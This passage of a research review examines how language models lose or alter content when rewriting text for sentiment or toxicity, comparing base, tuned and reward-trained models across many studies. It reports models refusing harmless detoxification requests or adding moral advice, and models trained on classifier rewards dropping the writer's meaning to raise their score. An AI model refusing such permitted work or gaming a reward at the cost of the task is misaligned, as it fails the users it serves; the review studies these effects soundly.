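Human raters saw much less content loss than one might infer from the automatic scores. On English sentiment, they rated the content preservation of the six systems they examined between 4.78 and 4.98 out of 5. GPT-3.5 received 4.96 without examples and 4.98 with them, the chat version of Llama-2-7B received 4.86, and a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B received 4.90. The Hindi ratings were nearly as high, from 4.70 to 4.94.

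The instructions asked raters about "style-independent content", so raters, unlike similarity scores, were not supposed to penalise changes that the new sentiment required. The researchers selected the systems with the best automatic scores for human rating. They collected no human ratings for detoxification, or for ChatGLM2 or Zephyr on any task.

The samples were small as well, at 50 outputs per system. An average of 4.78 means the ratings fell a total of 11 points short of the maximum, which could be eleven rewrites with minor alterations or three or four with serious ones. Even if all 50 outputs had been perfect, the true share of faulty rewrites could plausibly be as high as 6%. The ratings are good evidence that the better tuned models rarely ruin the content of a short review, but there are too few of them to measure how often such models make smaller mistakes, or to rank the systems.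 Mukherjee and colleagues write that both GPT-4 and the human raters rated fine-tuned models above prompted ones, but the human raters gave their highest rating for English content to GPT-3.5 with a prompt.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

No later study seems to have repeated the main comparison by having base and tuned versions of the same newer model rewrite the same sentences for sentiment or toxicity. The nearest work, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), tested a different task: how closely models reproduce the stylistic features of human writing. The base version of Llama 3.1 performed best overall in English, and davinci-002, an old base model, also did very well. On some texts, an instruction-tuned model failed completely, producing outputs with nearly the same stylistic scores whatever the original was like. This suggests that the model tends towards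 a default style, but it doesn't show that the model would drop facts when rewriting a text.

*Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning for rewriting Yelp reviews at five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. On a five-star scale, prompted GPT-4o-mini missed the requested level by 0.31 stars on average, and a fine-tuned model missed it by 0.22. But GPT-4o-mini kept more of the wording, scoring 47.6 against 45.2 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Here fine-tuning made the sentiment more accurate but preserved less of the wording, unlike in most of the 2024 results. Further training with rewards for both sentiment and consistency raised the average ROUGE-L to about 48.2 without making the sentiment less accurate, so the loss from fine-tuning was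 at least partly avoidable.

Newer models still remove toxicity more reliably than they preserve content. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes a dataset of hate speech with model-written rewrites, which had a style accuracy of 0.98 and a content preservation score of 0.74. Some of that gap may be unavoidable because hate speech often contains little non-toxic content to preserve.

The most recent models with comparable scores were tested on Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. In *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026) ran several commercial models on the 600 Tatar sentences from the 2025 PAN competition. The similarity scores in this test explicitly compare each rewrite with its source.

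| System | Attribute accuracy | Similarity to source |
|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 1.000 | 0.936 |
| Tatoxa | 0.982 | 0.859 |
| Gemini Pro v2.5 | 0.928 | 0.830 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.904 | 0.770 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.900 | 0.734 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.804 | 0.895 |
| Deleting words on a list | 0.777 | 0.896 |

GPT-5 Chat's rewrites scored 20 points lower on similarity than the human rewrites and were also more toxic, so the model could have avoided much of its content change. DeepSeek changed the text far less, but its scores were close to those of a program that just deletes listed words. Gemini did better than GPT-5 Chat and Claude on each measure.

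These gaps may be larger than they would be in English, because Tatar was among the hardest languages in the competition. They also depend on the test set. On a second set of 701 Tatar sentences that Alimova and colleagues prepared, Claude's similarity was 0.860 and GPT-5 Chat's was 0.812, compared with 0.952 for the human rewrites.

Tatoxa, the researchers' own system, is a much older multilingual model that they fine-tuned on about 31,000 pairs translated from Russian. For each sentence, it generates 180 candidates and picks one using a toxicity classifier and LaBSE similarity to the source. LaBSE also supplies the similarity score in the table, so Tatoxa chooses its outputs partly by a measure on which it is then tested. The commercial models had no such selection step. Tatoxa's lead over them resembles the 2024 result, where task-specific training beat general ability, but some of it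 may come from the selection step rather than the training.

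## Why instruction-tuned models change more than they are asked to

Avoidable content change has four main candidate explanations. Users may name the attribute they want changed without saying what to keep. Preference training may favour polished wording over faithful wording. Safety training may lead a model to soften or refuse harsh material. Some researchers also train rewriting models with an attribute classifier, which rewards attribute change regardless of what happens to the content. The evidence is strongest for this last explanation, but it applies only to specialised rewriting systems. General-purpose models also rewrite heavily, even when a user asks for small corrections.

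### Heavy rewriting after requests for small edits

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. An expert had commented on each first draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five kinds of request: a general revision, minimal edits, grammar corrections, completion and expansion. They could then compare each model's revision with the student's own.

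They computed an embedding of every draft and plotted how each revision moved it. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. Requests for completion and expansion caused the largest shifts, but requests for minimal edits or grammar corrections also caused large ones. GPT-5 mini moved the essays the furthest and Claude Haiku the least.

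The models also changed the vocabulary more than students did. Abdulhai and colleagues compared word frequencies before and after revision using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the frequencies are identical. Most student revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476, and GPT-5 mini's scored nearly three times as high as the students'. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns.

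Some edits changed what an essay argued. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, so the argument no longer made sense. The experts' comments given to the models may have asked for changes of content, which would conflict with a request to correct only the grammar. But the comments can't explain all the changes, because the models' emotional vocabulary shifted even more without them.

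An embedding shift is an imperfect measure of changed meaning. Embeddings reflect style and tone as well as claims, so making an essay more formal will shift its embedding even if every claim survives, while reversing a single comparison may hardly shift it. A two-dimensional plot also shows only the directions in which the texts vary most, which makes a shared change of style more visible than scattered changes of fact. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, used a different encoder and concluded that the core content survived when GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polished human texts. The variation in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, but 87% of the rewrites had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the original. A high similarity is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated texts score, however, and even the randomly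 paired reviews in Fu and colleagues' experiment scored high. Abdulhai and colleagues repeated their analysis with other encoders, so the common direction does not depend on the choice of encoder, but the reversed arguments are better evidence of changed meaning than the plots.

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) studied models asked to improve arguments, including the same self-driving essays. The average length of the longer texts fell by 5% to 37%, depending on the dataset, while very short arguments grew by about 40%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 merged sentences five to eight times per self-driving essay but seldom deleted one outright. The number of sentences a classifier labelled as premises fell by 4.9 to 8.9 per essay.

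Huber and Niklaus interpret this as the removal of fluff and conclude that the meaning did not change. But their measures of meaning cover sentiment, coherence and rhetorical structure, not whether each reason in the original is still there. The fall in premises doesn't show whether reasons were lost either, since a merged sentence can contain two reasons and still count once. In a sample of the texts, they found that the model sometimes invented references if the original cited any, so at least some of the changes were additions.

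Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked what readers can still infer about a writer after a model has polished the message. Four open models received the request "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." For a message m with a human-annotated level of toxicity s, the researchers had a classifier ρ estimate the toxicity of the original and of the polished version Π(m). They then calculated how much of the signal remained:

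$$\mathrm{Ret} = \frac{\mathrm{corr}(\rho(\Pi(m)),\, s)}{\mathrm{corr}(\rho(m),\, s)}$$

When Llama-3.1-8B polished the messages, the correlation used to measure the toxicity signal fell from 0.830 to 0.345, so 42% of the signal remained. By the same kind of measure, at least 98% of the sentiment and topic signals remained. Rewording alone doesn't explain the difference. Llama changed 36% of the tokens (words or parts of words), while translating the messages into German and back changed 21% but preserved 92% of the toxicity signal. Retraining the classifier on polished messages recovered only 39% of the lost toxicity signal, because mildly and severely hostile messages had become nearly identical.

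Nobody had asked the models to detoxify these messages, so they should have kept the hostility as part of the content. The good results for sentiment and topic are less informative than they look because the classifiers sorted messages into only three sentiments and six topics. They would miss an error such as the wrong waiter's name in a polished restaurant review.

### Requests that name only the attribute

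The instruction "Make this review positive" doesn't specify which details to keep. A person would probably assume that a rewritten restaurant review should still mention the same waiter and wine, but an entirely new positive review also satisfies the literal request. How much of the original the model keeps therefore depends on its training.

The clearest test of this explanation comes from computer code. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, inserted one or two small bugs into each of 400 working Python programs, so they knew the smallest correct repair. If C is the broken program, G the smallest repair and M the model's repair, the excess edit is

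$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

where d is the share of tokens that differ between two programs, roughly speaking. An E of 0 means that the model changed no more than necessary. In one program with a one-line bug, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, and the result passed the same tests as the one-line repair.

The researchers first asked each model to fix the program, then added an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible. The average excess edit fell from 0.195 to 0.131, with decreases in all 50 combinations of model and settings. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the models did not make smaller edits by fixing fewer bugs. The missing instruction therefore accounted for about a third of the excess.

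Chen and Chen's comparison of four requests is closer to sentiment transfer and detoxification, since the models were rewriting ordinary messages.

| Request | Qwen3-14B: tokens changed | Qwen3-14B: toxicity signal kept | Llama-3.1-8B: tokens changed | Llama-3.1-8B: toxicity signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only the grammar | 3% | 100% | 6% | 98% |
| Polish, keep the meaning | 10% | 94% | 36% | 42% |
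| Polish, keep the exact tone | 2% | 100% | 37% | 64% |
| Make it more professional | 29% | 60% | 63% | 28% |

The wording of the request affects how models edit, but the effect differs between models. When asked to keep the tone, Qwen3-14B almost stopped editing. Llama changed as many tokens as it did under the ordinary polishing request but preserved more of the hostility. Its typical output was 35% longer than the original, compared with 12% longer under the ordinary request.

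A missing instruction to preserve content can't explain losses in experiments whose prompts included one. Mukherjee and colleagues included one in their few-shot prompts, and Im and colleagues told their models to preserve the original meaning. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024) asked an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model for "only minimal changes" to an argument in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*. The model's output still had a word-level similarity to the original of only 0.394, on a scale where an exact copy scores 1.

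A model can also misunderstand the request and reply to the text instead of rewriting it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Robustness and Instruction-following in LLM-Powered Multi-Style Text Rewritting*, had models rewrite 531 social media messages three times each, in humorous and other playful styles. Three native English speakers judged that GPT-3.5 altered the meaning in 15.8% of its rewrites, added content in 10.5% and did some other task, such as answering the message, in 5.4%. For a Llama 2 model tuned on general instructions, the rates were 21.4%, 12.8% and 8.9%. Adding 32,000 rewriting examples to its training data lowered them to 16.0%, 10.3% and 5.9%, so part of the problem was that the model had not learned what rewriting involves. These rates are weak evidence about sentiment transfer or detoxification, because jokes and memes invite additions.

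Experiments on code and on polishing support this explanation, but only as a partial cause. None of these studies varied only the preservation instruction on a sentiment or toxicity benchmark.

### Preference training and polished text

A language model generates the whole rewrite token by token instead of editing the source in place, so a word from the source survives only if the model generates it again. Preference training could make that less likely. If annotators choose the smoother of two responses without checking it against the source, training will make smooth wording more likely even when it drops a detail.

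Post-training, which is everything developers do to a base model after its initial training, changes how models write. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same openings of human texts to continue. They kept only continuations about as long as the human ones. Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the continuations by post-trained models and 9.2% of those by base models. In all five genres tested, the post-trained models' continuations also shared shorter word sequences with a large collection of human writing than the base models' did. But these models were continuing text, so they had no source sentence to preserve, and they had gone through both supervised tuning and preference training.

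Readers can prefer a less faithful rewrite. Ziegenbein and colleagues asked people to compare rewrites of inappropriate arguments by five versions of LLaMA and by human writers. The version rated lowest for preserving meaning (2.65 out of 5) had the best average rank (1.89 out of 6), and the version rated highest (4.75) had the worst (5.15). A model trained on such preferences would learn to change more content. However, the raters agreed only moderately, and they judged as readers, so the original writers might have chosen differently. The task also allowed content changes, because an argument can be inappropriate in its content as well as its wording.

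Other results cast doubt on preference training as the main cause. Ziegenbein and colleagues tuned four base models on general instructions, without preference training, and compared them with the untuned versions. Both kinds of prompt asked for minimal changes.

| Model | Word-level similarity: base | Word-level similarity: tuned | Semantic similarity: base | Semantic similarity: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
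| OPT | 0.292 | 0.263 | 0.414 | 0.508 |
| BLOOM | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.476 | 0.557 |
| GPT-J | 0.419 | 0.340 | 0.503 | 0.556 |
| LLaMA | 0.528 | 0.394 | 0.606 | 0.620 |

All four tuned models reused less of the original wording than their base versions, so supervised tuning alone was enough to make them reword more. But they also scored higher on BERTScore, which measures semantic similarity by matching words by their embeddings, so more rewording evidently doesn't have to mean more lost content. Mukherjee and colleagues similarly found that the preference-trained chat versions of Llama 2 preserved about as much content as their base models, or slightly more, on English sentiment.

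A related effect is that tuned models tend to give similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much each training stage contributed to this in Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage. In the version trained to reason before answering, supervised tuning removed 62% of the base model's semantic diversity, and preference training with DPO removed another 4%. In the ordinary instruction-following version, supervised tuning removed 38% and DPO 23%. The two versions went through the same kinds of training in the same order but on different data, so the loss can't be attributed to preference training in general. Diversity also differs from content preservation, since a model could give the same faithful rewrite every time.

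Preference training can teach a model to edit less. Zhu and colleagues generated eight repairs for each broken program, kept those that worked, and used DPO to train a small model to prefer the smallest edit over the largest. On kinds of bug it had not seen in training, its excess edit was 0.092, about half that of a model they had rewarded only for working code (0.189). What annotators or automatic rankings favour therefore matters more than the use of preferences itself. Ordinary preference data may plausibly favour polish at the expense of content, but no experiment here isolates its effect on sentiment transfer or detoxification.

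### Safety training and harsh material

Developers train models to decline harmful requests and avoid producing abusive text. A detoxification request is harmless, but it contains the kind of language the model has learned to refuse. The model may therefore refuse the request, add moral advice to the rewrite, or remove the criticism along with the insult.

The refusal rates given earlier show that the first two are common. Im and colleagues also examined which inputs trigger them and found that, for nearly every model, refused texts were more toxic on average than the datasets they came from. The share of texts about nationality was 1.63 times as high among the refusals as in the data, and the share about religion was 1.49 times as high. Swear words were less important, as only about 20% of the refused texts in HateXplain contained any.

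Refusals also affect the datasets that researchers build with models. *LLM in the Loop* used GPT-4o mini to write its non-toxic versions because that model refused less often than GPT-4o in preliminary tests, but some texts still triggered a safety response.

Softening is harder to attribute to safety training. In Chen and Chen's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B refused to polish 7.5% of the messages in the toxicity data, nearly all of them very hostile, and 4.4% of the tweets in the sentiment data. The Qwen models refused at most 0.1% in any dataset. Llama retained 42% of the toxicity signal when these refusals are excluded, and 31% when the refusal text is counted as the polished message. Most of the loss therefore came from messages Llama did rewrite. It removed the profanity from 82% of the messages that contained any, compared with 26% for Qwen3-14B.

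When Llama was asked only to correct the grammar of messages, 98% of the toxicity signal remained. This suggests that safety training doesn't stop Llama from reproducing hostile language, since it should then have softened these messages too. A simpler explanation is that Llama learned to associate good writing with courtesy, so it removes hostility when asked to polish a message or make it professional. It could have learned this at any stage of its training.

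Differences between models and subjects are consistent with safety training causing refusals, but these studies did not compare the same model with and without that training. A link between safety training and softening is only plausible. Refusals and softening are probably smaller problems in sentiment transfer than in detoxification, since most complaints about restaurants and products contain little that a model would refuse to repeat.

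### Rewards for changing the attribute

Some rewriting models are trained with reinforcement learning, using the score from a sentiment or toxicity classifier as the reward. Because text unrelated to the source can also score well, researchers usually add a second score for similarity to the source. The relative weights of the two scores determine how much content the model can drop and still increase its total reward.

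Ziegenbein and colleagues tested this directly. They started with the instruction-tuned LLaMA model and trained it on about 35,500 arguments that a classifier had labelled inappropriate, for example because they were abusive or excessively emotional. For an original argument x and a rewrite ŷ, the reward was a weighted sum:

$$r(x, \hat{y}) = w \cdot \mathrm{app}(\hat{y}) + (1 - w) \cdot \mathrm{sim}(x, \hat{y})$$

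Here app is a classifier's estimate of how appropriate the rewrite is, sim is the rewrite's BERTScore similarity to the original, and w is the weight on appropriateness. (The paper's formula puts the weight on similarity, but the names and results of its models only make sense if the weight is on appropriateness.) A small penalty discouraged the model from moving far from its starting point.

The researchers trained four versions with different weights. In the table, appropriateness is the share of inappropriate arguments that a classifier judged appropriate after rewriting, and the last column is the average human rating of how well the rewrites preserved meaning.

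| Version | Appropriateness | Semantic similarity | Word-level similarity | Human rating for meaning (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.621 | 0.620 | 0.394 | 4.17 |
| w = 0.4 | 0.373 | 0.808 | 0.731 | 4.75 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.827 | 0.471 | 0.299 | 3.38 |
| w = 0.6 | 0.933 | 0.359 | 0.114 | 2.96 |
| w = 1 | 0.960 | 0.253 | 0.048 | 2.65 |
| Human writers | 0.773 | 0.391 | 0.180 | 3.48 |

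As the weight on appropriateness rose, content preservation fell on every measure, including the human ratings. The model, training data and prompt stayed the same, so the change in reward caused the difference. With w = 1, the reward gave no weight to content preservation, and the rewrites shared almost no wording with the originals.

The largest change came between 0.4 and 0.5, and the formula shows why a small adjustment had such a large effect. Giving up an amount Δs of similarity to gain Δa of appropriateness raises the reward only if

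$$w \, \Delta a > (1 - w) \, \Delta s$$

From w = 0.4 to w = 0.5, appropriateness rises by 0.454 and similarity falls by 0.337. At a weight of 0.4, the gain adds about 0.18 to the reward and the loss subtracts about 0.20, so the change lowers the reward. At 0.5, the gain adds about 0.23 and the loss subtracts about 0.17, so the same change raises it. This calculation is approximate because the table reports the share of accepted rewrites, while the reward used the classifier's scores, but it shows how a model can switch abruptly from light editing to wholesale rewriting.

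Some of the content loss was unavoidable. Human rewrites also scored low on similarity to the originals, lower than those of the version trained with equal weights. But the version with w = 1 also made unwanted changes. Raters commented that it occasionally reversed or neutralised the writer's position, either by changing a single word or by adding counterarguments. This happened particularly with short arguments.

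Zhu and colleagues saw the same effect in code. The model they rewarded only for passing tests changed more code than necessary, with an excess edit of 0.189. When they subtracted the excess edit from the reward, the excess edit fell to 0.050 and the share of working repairs rose from 73.5% to 78.2%.

Classifier rewards are a demonstrated cause of content loss in the systems that use them. They can't directly explain the behaviour of general-purpose chat models unless developers also trained those models against a sentiment or toxicity classifier. Preference training would create a similar incentive to drop content if its reward model scored helpfulness or politeness without comparing the output to the source text.

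### An experiment that could separate the causes

Comparing a published base model with its instruction-tuned version can't show which part of the training changed its rewriting. As *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) points out, such pairs also differ in training data, training length and technical details. That study instead compared supervised tuning, DPO directly on a base model, and DPO after supervised tuning, to see how each affected repetition and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Researchers could adapt this design to study rewriting.

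Researchers would first tune a base model on ordinary instructions, leaving out safety examples, and then train three more models from it. The first would learn from the preferences of judges who compared pairs of responses without seeing any source text. The second would learn from the same pairs, but its judges would see the source and penalise lost or invented content. The third would be trained further on safety examples alone. All four models would then rewrite the same reviews and toxic comments, once with an instruction to preserve everything except the sentiment or toxicity and once without it.

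Each explanation predicts a different result. If models lose content because the prompt doesn't ask them to keep it, an explicit instruction to do so should remove most of the loss in every model. If they lose it because they have learned to prefer polished text, training on preferences from judges who did not see the source text should increase the loss, while training on preferences from judges who saw it should not. If safety training is the cause, it should increase the loss mainly in toxic comments and have little effect on mild restaurant reviews. To test these predictions, annotators would need to mark deletions, substitutions and additions by hand. Researchers would also have to compare models that achieve the requested sentiment or toxicity at similar rates, since a model can preserve more content just by changing fewer sentences.

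Developers would also need to take care with the responses used for supervised tuning, because these often come from other tuned models. For example, Olmo 3's instruction data includes responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Karouzos and colleagues. A model that imitates such responses could pick up a polished style before its own preference training begins.

Researchers could use existing models, rather than train new ones, to find the stage at which content loss appears. The developers of Olmo 3 and of Tülu 3, a family based on Llama, have released copies from after supervised tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, which researchers could run on a rewriting benchmark. The results would not show whether the method or the data at that stage was responsible.

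Even this comparison depends on the prompt format. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) tested Tülu models on revising text to meet exact constraints. On one group of tasks, the model trained with reinforcement learning beat the DPO model by 3.1 percentage points when both received plain text. When each received its own chat format, the DPO model led by 15.8 points. A benchmark that used only one format could therefore lead researchers to blame the wrong stage of training.

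## Lost and altered content in sentiment benchmarks

Such an experiment would need longer reviews than the usual benchmark provides. Most tests of sentiment transfer use single sentences from Yelp reviews, which contain few details for a model to lose. Experiments on full-length film reviews show much larger changes. Researchers ran many of these experiments to explain or test classifiers.

### The Yelp benchmark

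Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, labeled Yelp restaurant reviews with more than three stars as positive and those with fewer than three as negative, then gave every sentence its review's label. They called this an oversimplification, since some sentences only give background. Such sentences are more common in long reviews, so they removed reviews of more than ten sentences. They also removed sentences of more than 15 words. This left about 350,000 positive and 250,000 negative sentences.

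Human judges marked 37 of 500 randomly chosen test sentences as neutral. For example, "Came here with my wife and her grandmother!" is labeled positive but contains no opinion to reverse, so any negative version has to add one. One system produced "came here with my wife and hated her!" Shen and colleagues' own system replaced the grandmother with a son, which changed a fact and left the sentence neutral.

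In *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2018) released a test set of 500 positive and 500 negative Yelp sentences that many later papers use. They hired crowd workers to write a reference rewrite of each sentence and told them to flip the sentiment and preserve the content.

They also checked how far the workers had done so. Their method treats a phrase as a sentiment marker if it is much more frequent in one class of reviews than in the other. For a phrase u and a sentiment v, the score is

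$$s(u, v) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(u, D_v) + 1}{\mathrm{count}(u, D_{v'}) + 1}$$

where $D_v$ is the set of sentences with that sentiment and $D_{v'}$ the set with the opposite one. On Yelp, a phrase needed a score above 15 to count as a marker, and all other words counted as content. The workers kept 61% of the content words, leaving aside very common words such as "the".

Most of the missing 39% was harmless. Li and colleagues examined a sample of the places where workers had departed from the expected pattern. Of the content words that had changed, 70% were unimportant, such as "whole" in "whole experience", and 18% were paraphrases, such as "price" for "charge". The other 12% expressed sentiment that the method had missed. Raters gave the references an average of 4.5 out of 5 for content.

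Even so, the references are imperfect. Only 75% scored at least 4 out of 5 on each of grammar, content and sentiment, and only 44% of the references for a similar set of Amazon sentences did. In *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2019) considered one reference per sentence too unreliable for automatic scoring and paid for three more for each Yelp test sentence.

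### Why short sentences hide content loss

"Thank you amanda, i will be back!" contains about three things to preserve or reverse: the thanks, the name and the plan to return. A full review might contain thirty. Suppose a model damages each detail with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. It then keeps all k details intact in $0.98^k$ of its rewrites, which is 96% for two details and 55% for thirty. Its benchmark results would therefore look almost perfect even though it would damage nearly half of the long reviews.

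Any given detail may also be more likely to be lost in a longer text. When models improved essays, they tended to shorten the long ones and merge their sentences, and merging can't happen in a text that is a single seven-word sentence.

When a model rewrites a short sentence with only one opinion, it also avoids some decisions that a full review would require. A full review might praise the food, complain about the wait and blame the wait on a broken oven. To make it positive, the model has to decide which opinions to reverse, whether to mention the oven, and how to keep the result consistent.

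Mukherjee, Kasner and Dušek left sentences of fewer than five words out of their Amazon dataset because they found content preservation hard to evaluate in them. The remaining sentences averaged only 13 words. The near-perfect human ratings for content in the 2024 comparison of base and tuned models also come from short review sentences, so they are weak evidence of how those models would rewrite a page of text.

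### Content errors in real outputs

Mukherjee and colleagues print several systems' rewrites of the sentence about Amanda, which the systems had to make negative.

| Writer | Rewrite | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | no thanks amanda, i won't be back! | The thanks becomes a refusal |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | I will not be back, Amanda, thank you. | None of substance |
| GPT-3.5, four examples | thank you amanda, i will never be back ! | "Never" is stronger than needed |
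| Mistral-7B-Instruct, four examples | Thank you Amanda, I won't be back. | None of substance |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | thanks amanda, i will never return. | "Never" is stronger than needed |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B, no examples | amanda, i will be back! | The thanks is gone, and the plan to return is not reversed |
| Older specialised system | sorry amanda, i will not be back. | An apology replaces the thanks |

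The human writer changed more than some of the models did. "No thanks" declines an offer, but no one makes an offer in the source. The writer did have a reason to change the thanks, because "Thank you Amanda, I won't be back" could be a friendly goodbye from someone who is moving away. It is debatable whether the thanks is content or part of the sentiment, and scoring outputs against the human reference treats the writer's choice as correct.

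The other printed example, "also matt wasn't that cool and not that helpful", had to become positive. In the reference, Matt is "super cool and helpful". All six systems kept his name and mentioned both qualities, but each added at least one "very", "really" or "super", so a mild complaint became strong praise. This change was avoidable, since "Matt was cool and helpful" is already positive, although a request for a positive version doesn't specify how positive. Llama-2-Chat reversed only half of the complaint, writing that Matt "wasn't that cool, and he was very helpful".

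These examples show kinds of error, not how often they occur. Llama-2-Chat did worst on both sentences, yet human raters gave it the highest average score for changing the sentiment of English reviews. The loose examples in the few-shot prompt may also have encouraged some changes in content. Another of those examples turns staff who respected a young customer into staff who tried to take advantage of the customer's youth.

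Systems that predate large language models made much cruder errors. Li and colleagues give several rewrites of "we sit down and we got some really slow and lazy service". The system by Shen and colleagues wrote "we went down and we were a good, friendly food". DeleteAndRetrieve praised the place instead of the service: "we got very nice place to sit down and we got some service."

Another of Li and colleagues' systems simply retrieved a positive sentence with similar content from the training data. It replaced the complaint about slow service with another customer's praise for a massive veggie hoagie. A classifier labeled 95.4% of this system's Yelp outputs as having the right sentiment, but human raters gave its outputs only 2.7 out of 5 for content.

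Shen and colleagues saw the same problem in the rival system that had turned the grandmother sentence into hatred of a wife. That system, trained with direct guidance from a sentiment classifier, changed "my goodness it was so gross" into a remark about a husband's phenomenal steak. Judges found the right sentiment in 70.8% of its outputs, against 62.6% for Shen and colleagues' system, but the two systems scored almost the same when judges also considered whether the outputs kept the original meaning (41.0% and 41.5%).

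### The first prompted rewrites

Reif, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models*, were among the first to replace trained rewriting systems with a prompt. They mainly used LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters, and a version that Google had trained further on conversations. They gave the model examples of unrelated rewrites, such as making a sentence scarier or more flowery, and then asked it to make a new sentence more positive or more negative. The same examples could therefore be used for any style.

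On Yelp, the conversational model reached 90.6% accuracy with this prompt, compared with 85.9% for Luo and colleagues' trained system. But its BLEU score against the human references was 10.4, far below the trained system's 55.1. Reif and colleagues attributed the low BLEU scores partly to added information and partly to different wording, and reported that the models often invented content.

One of their examples shows both problems. The source is "ever since joes has changed hands it's just gotten worse and worse", and the reference changes only the last words, to "better and better". The model wrote that "the establishment has continued to provide excellent service" and had improved steadily since the change of ownership. It dropped the restaurant's name and added a claim about the service, which the reviewer never mentioned. "Continued" also implies that the service was already excellent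 before the sale.

Human raters still judged the prompted rewrites to be about as good as human-written ones, including on meaning. This is partly because their instructions let them accept extra information as long as the people, events and objects stayed the same, so an invented compliment didn't have to lower a rewrite's score. The prompt may also have led the model to add content, because its examples changed content freely. In one, a man ringing a bell outside a grocery store became a man with balloons outside a circus.

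The model's 16 candidates for each sentence included more faithful wording, and Reif and colleagues tried selecting the candidate with the highest BLEU against the source. The table gives accuracy before the slash and BLEU against the human references after it.

| Model and prompt | Without selection | Candidate closest to the source |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, request only | 69.7 / 28.6 | 31.4 / 61.5 |
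| LaMDA, unrelated examples | 79.6 / 16.1 | 65.0 / 49.3 |
| Conversational LaMDA, unrelated examples | 90.6 / 10.4 | 73.7 / 40.6 |
| Conversational LaMDA, five sentiment examples | 94.3 / 13.6 | 81.3 / 47.6 |

Selection raised BLEU by at least 30 points in all four rows and lowered accuracy by 13 to 38 points. With five sentiment examples and selection, the conversational model came within 5 points of the trained system's accuracy and within 8 points of its BLEU.

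The two versions of LaMDA also offer an early comparison of a base model with a further-trained one. When prompted with unrelated examples, the conversational version was 11 points more accurate than the base model and scored about 6 points lower on BLEU. These differences may not be due to training alone, because the conversational version received the prompt as a dialogue and the base model received it as running text.

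### Counterfactual film reviews

Research on counterfactual examples uses longer texts. A counterfactual here is a text edited as little as possible so that a classifier gives it a different label. If replacing "dull" with "gripping" changes a film review's label from negative to positive, the classifier probably relied on that word. The task resembles sentiment transfer but explicitly requires small edits.

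Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, tested seven instruction-tuned models on film reviews from IMDb. Their plain prompt asked for minimal changes that would flip the label. Their guided prompt had two steps: the model first listed the words responsible for the label and then changed as few of those words as possible. The researchers measured edit distance as

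$$\frac{\mathrm{lev}(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}$$

where lev is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original x into the edited text x′, and the vertical bars denote length. An unchanged copy scores 0. Turning "The pasta was cold." into "The pasta was hot." takes three edits in 19 characters and scores 0.16.

| Model | Plain: labels flipped | Plain: edit distance | Guided: labels flipped | Guided: edit distance |
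|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.2% | 0.236 | 78.5% | 0.126 |
| GPT-4 | 99.6% | 0.226 | 97.2% | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 0.560 | 93.6% | 0.389 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100.0% | 0.642 | 98.6% | 0.413 |
| Llama 2 7B | 64.7% | 0.680 | 76.6% | 0.546 |
| Llama 2 13B | 66.7% | 0.715 | 51.1% | 0.533 |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.522 | 91.0% | 0.453 |

GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o flipped the same share of labels with the plain prompt, but GPT-4o's edits were more than twice as large, even though both models were instructed to change as little as possible. Most of GPT-4o's extra editing was therefore unnecessary for flipping the label. Human experts who made small edits to 488 IMDb reviews to challenge classifiers had an average edit distance of 0.136, close to GPT-4's result with guidance.

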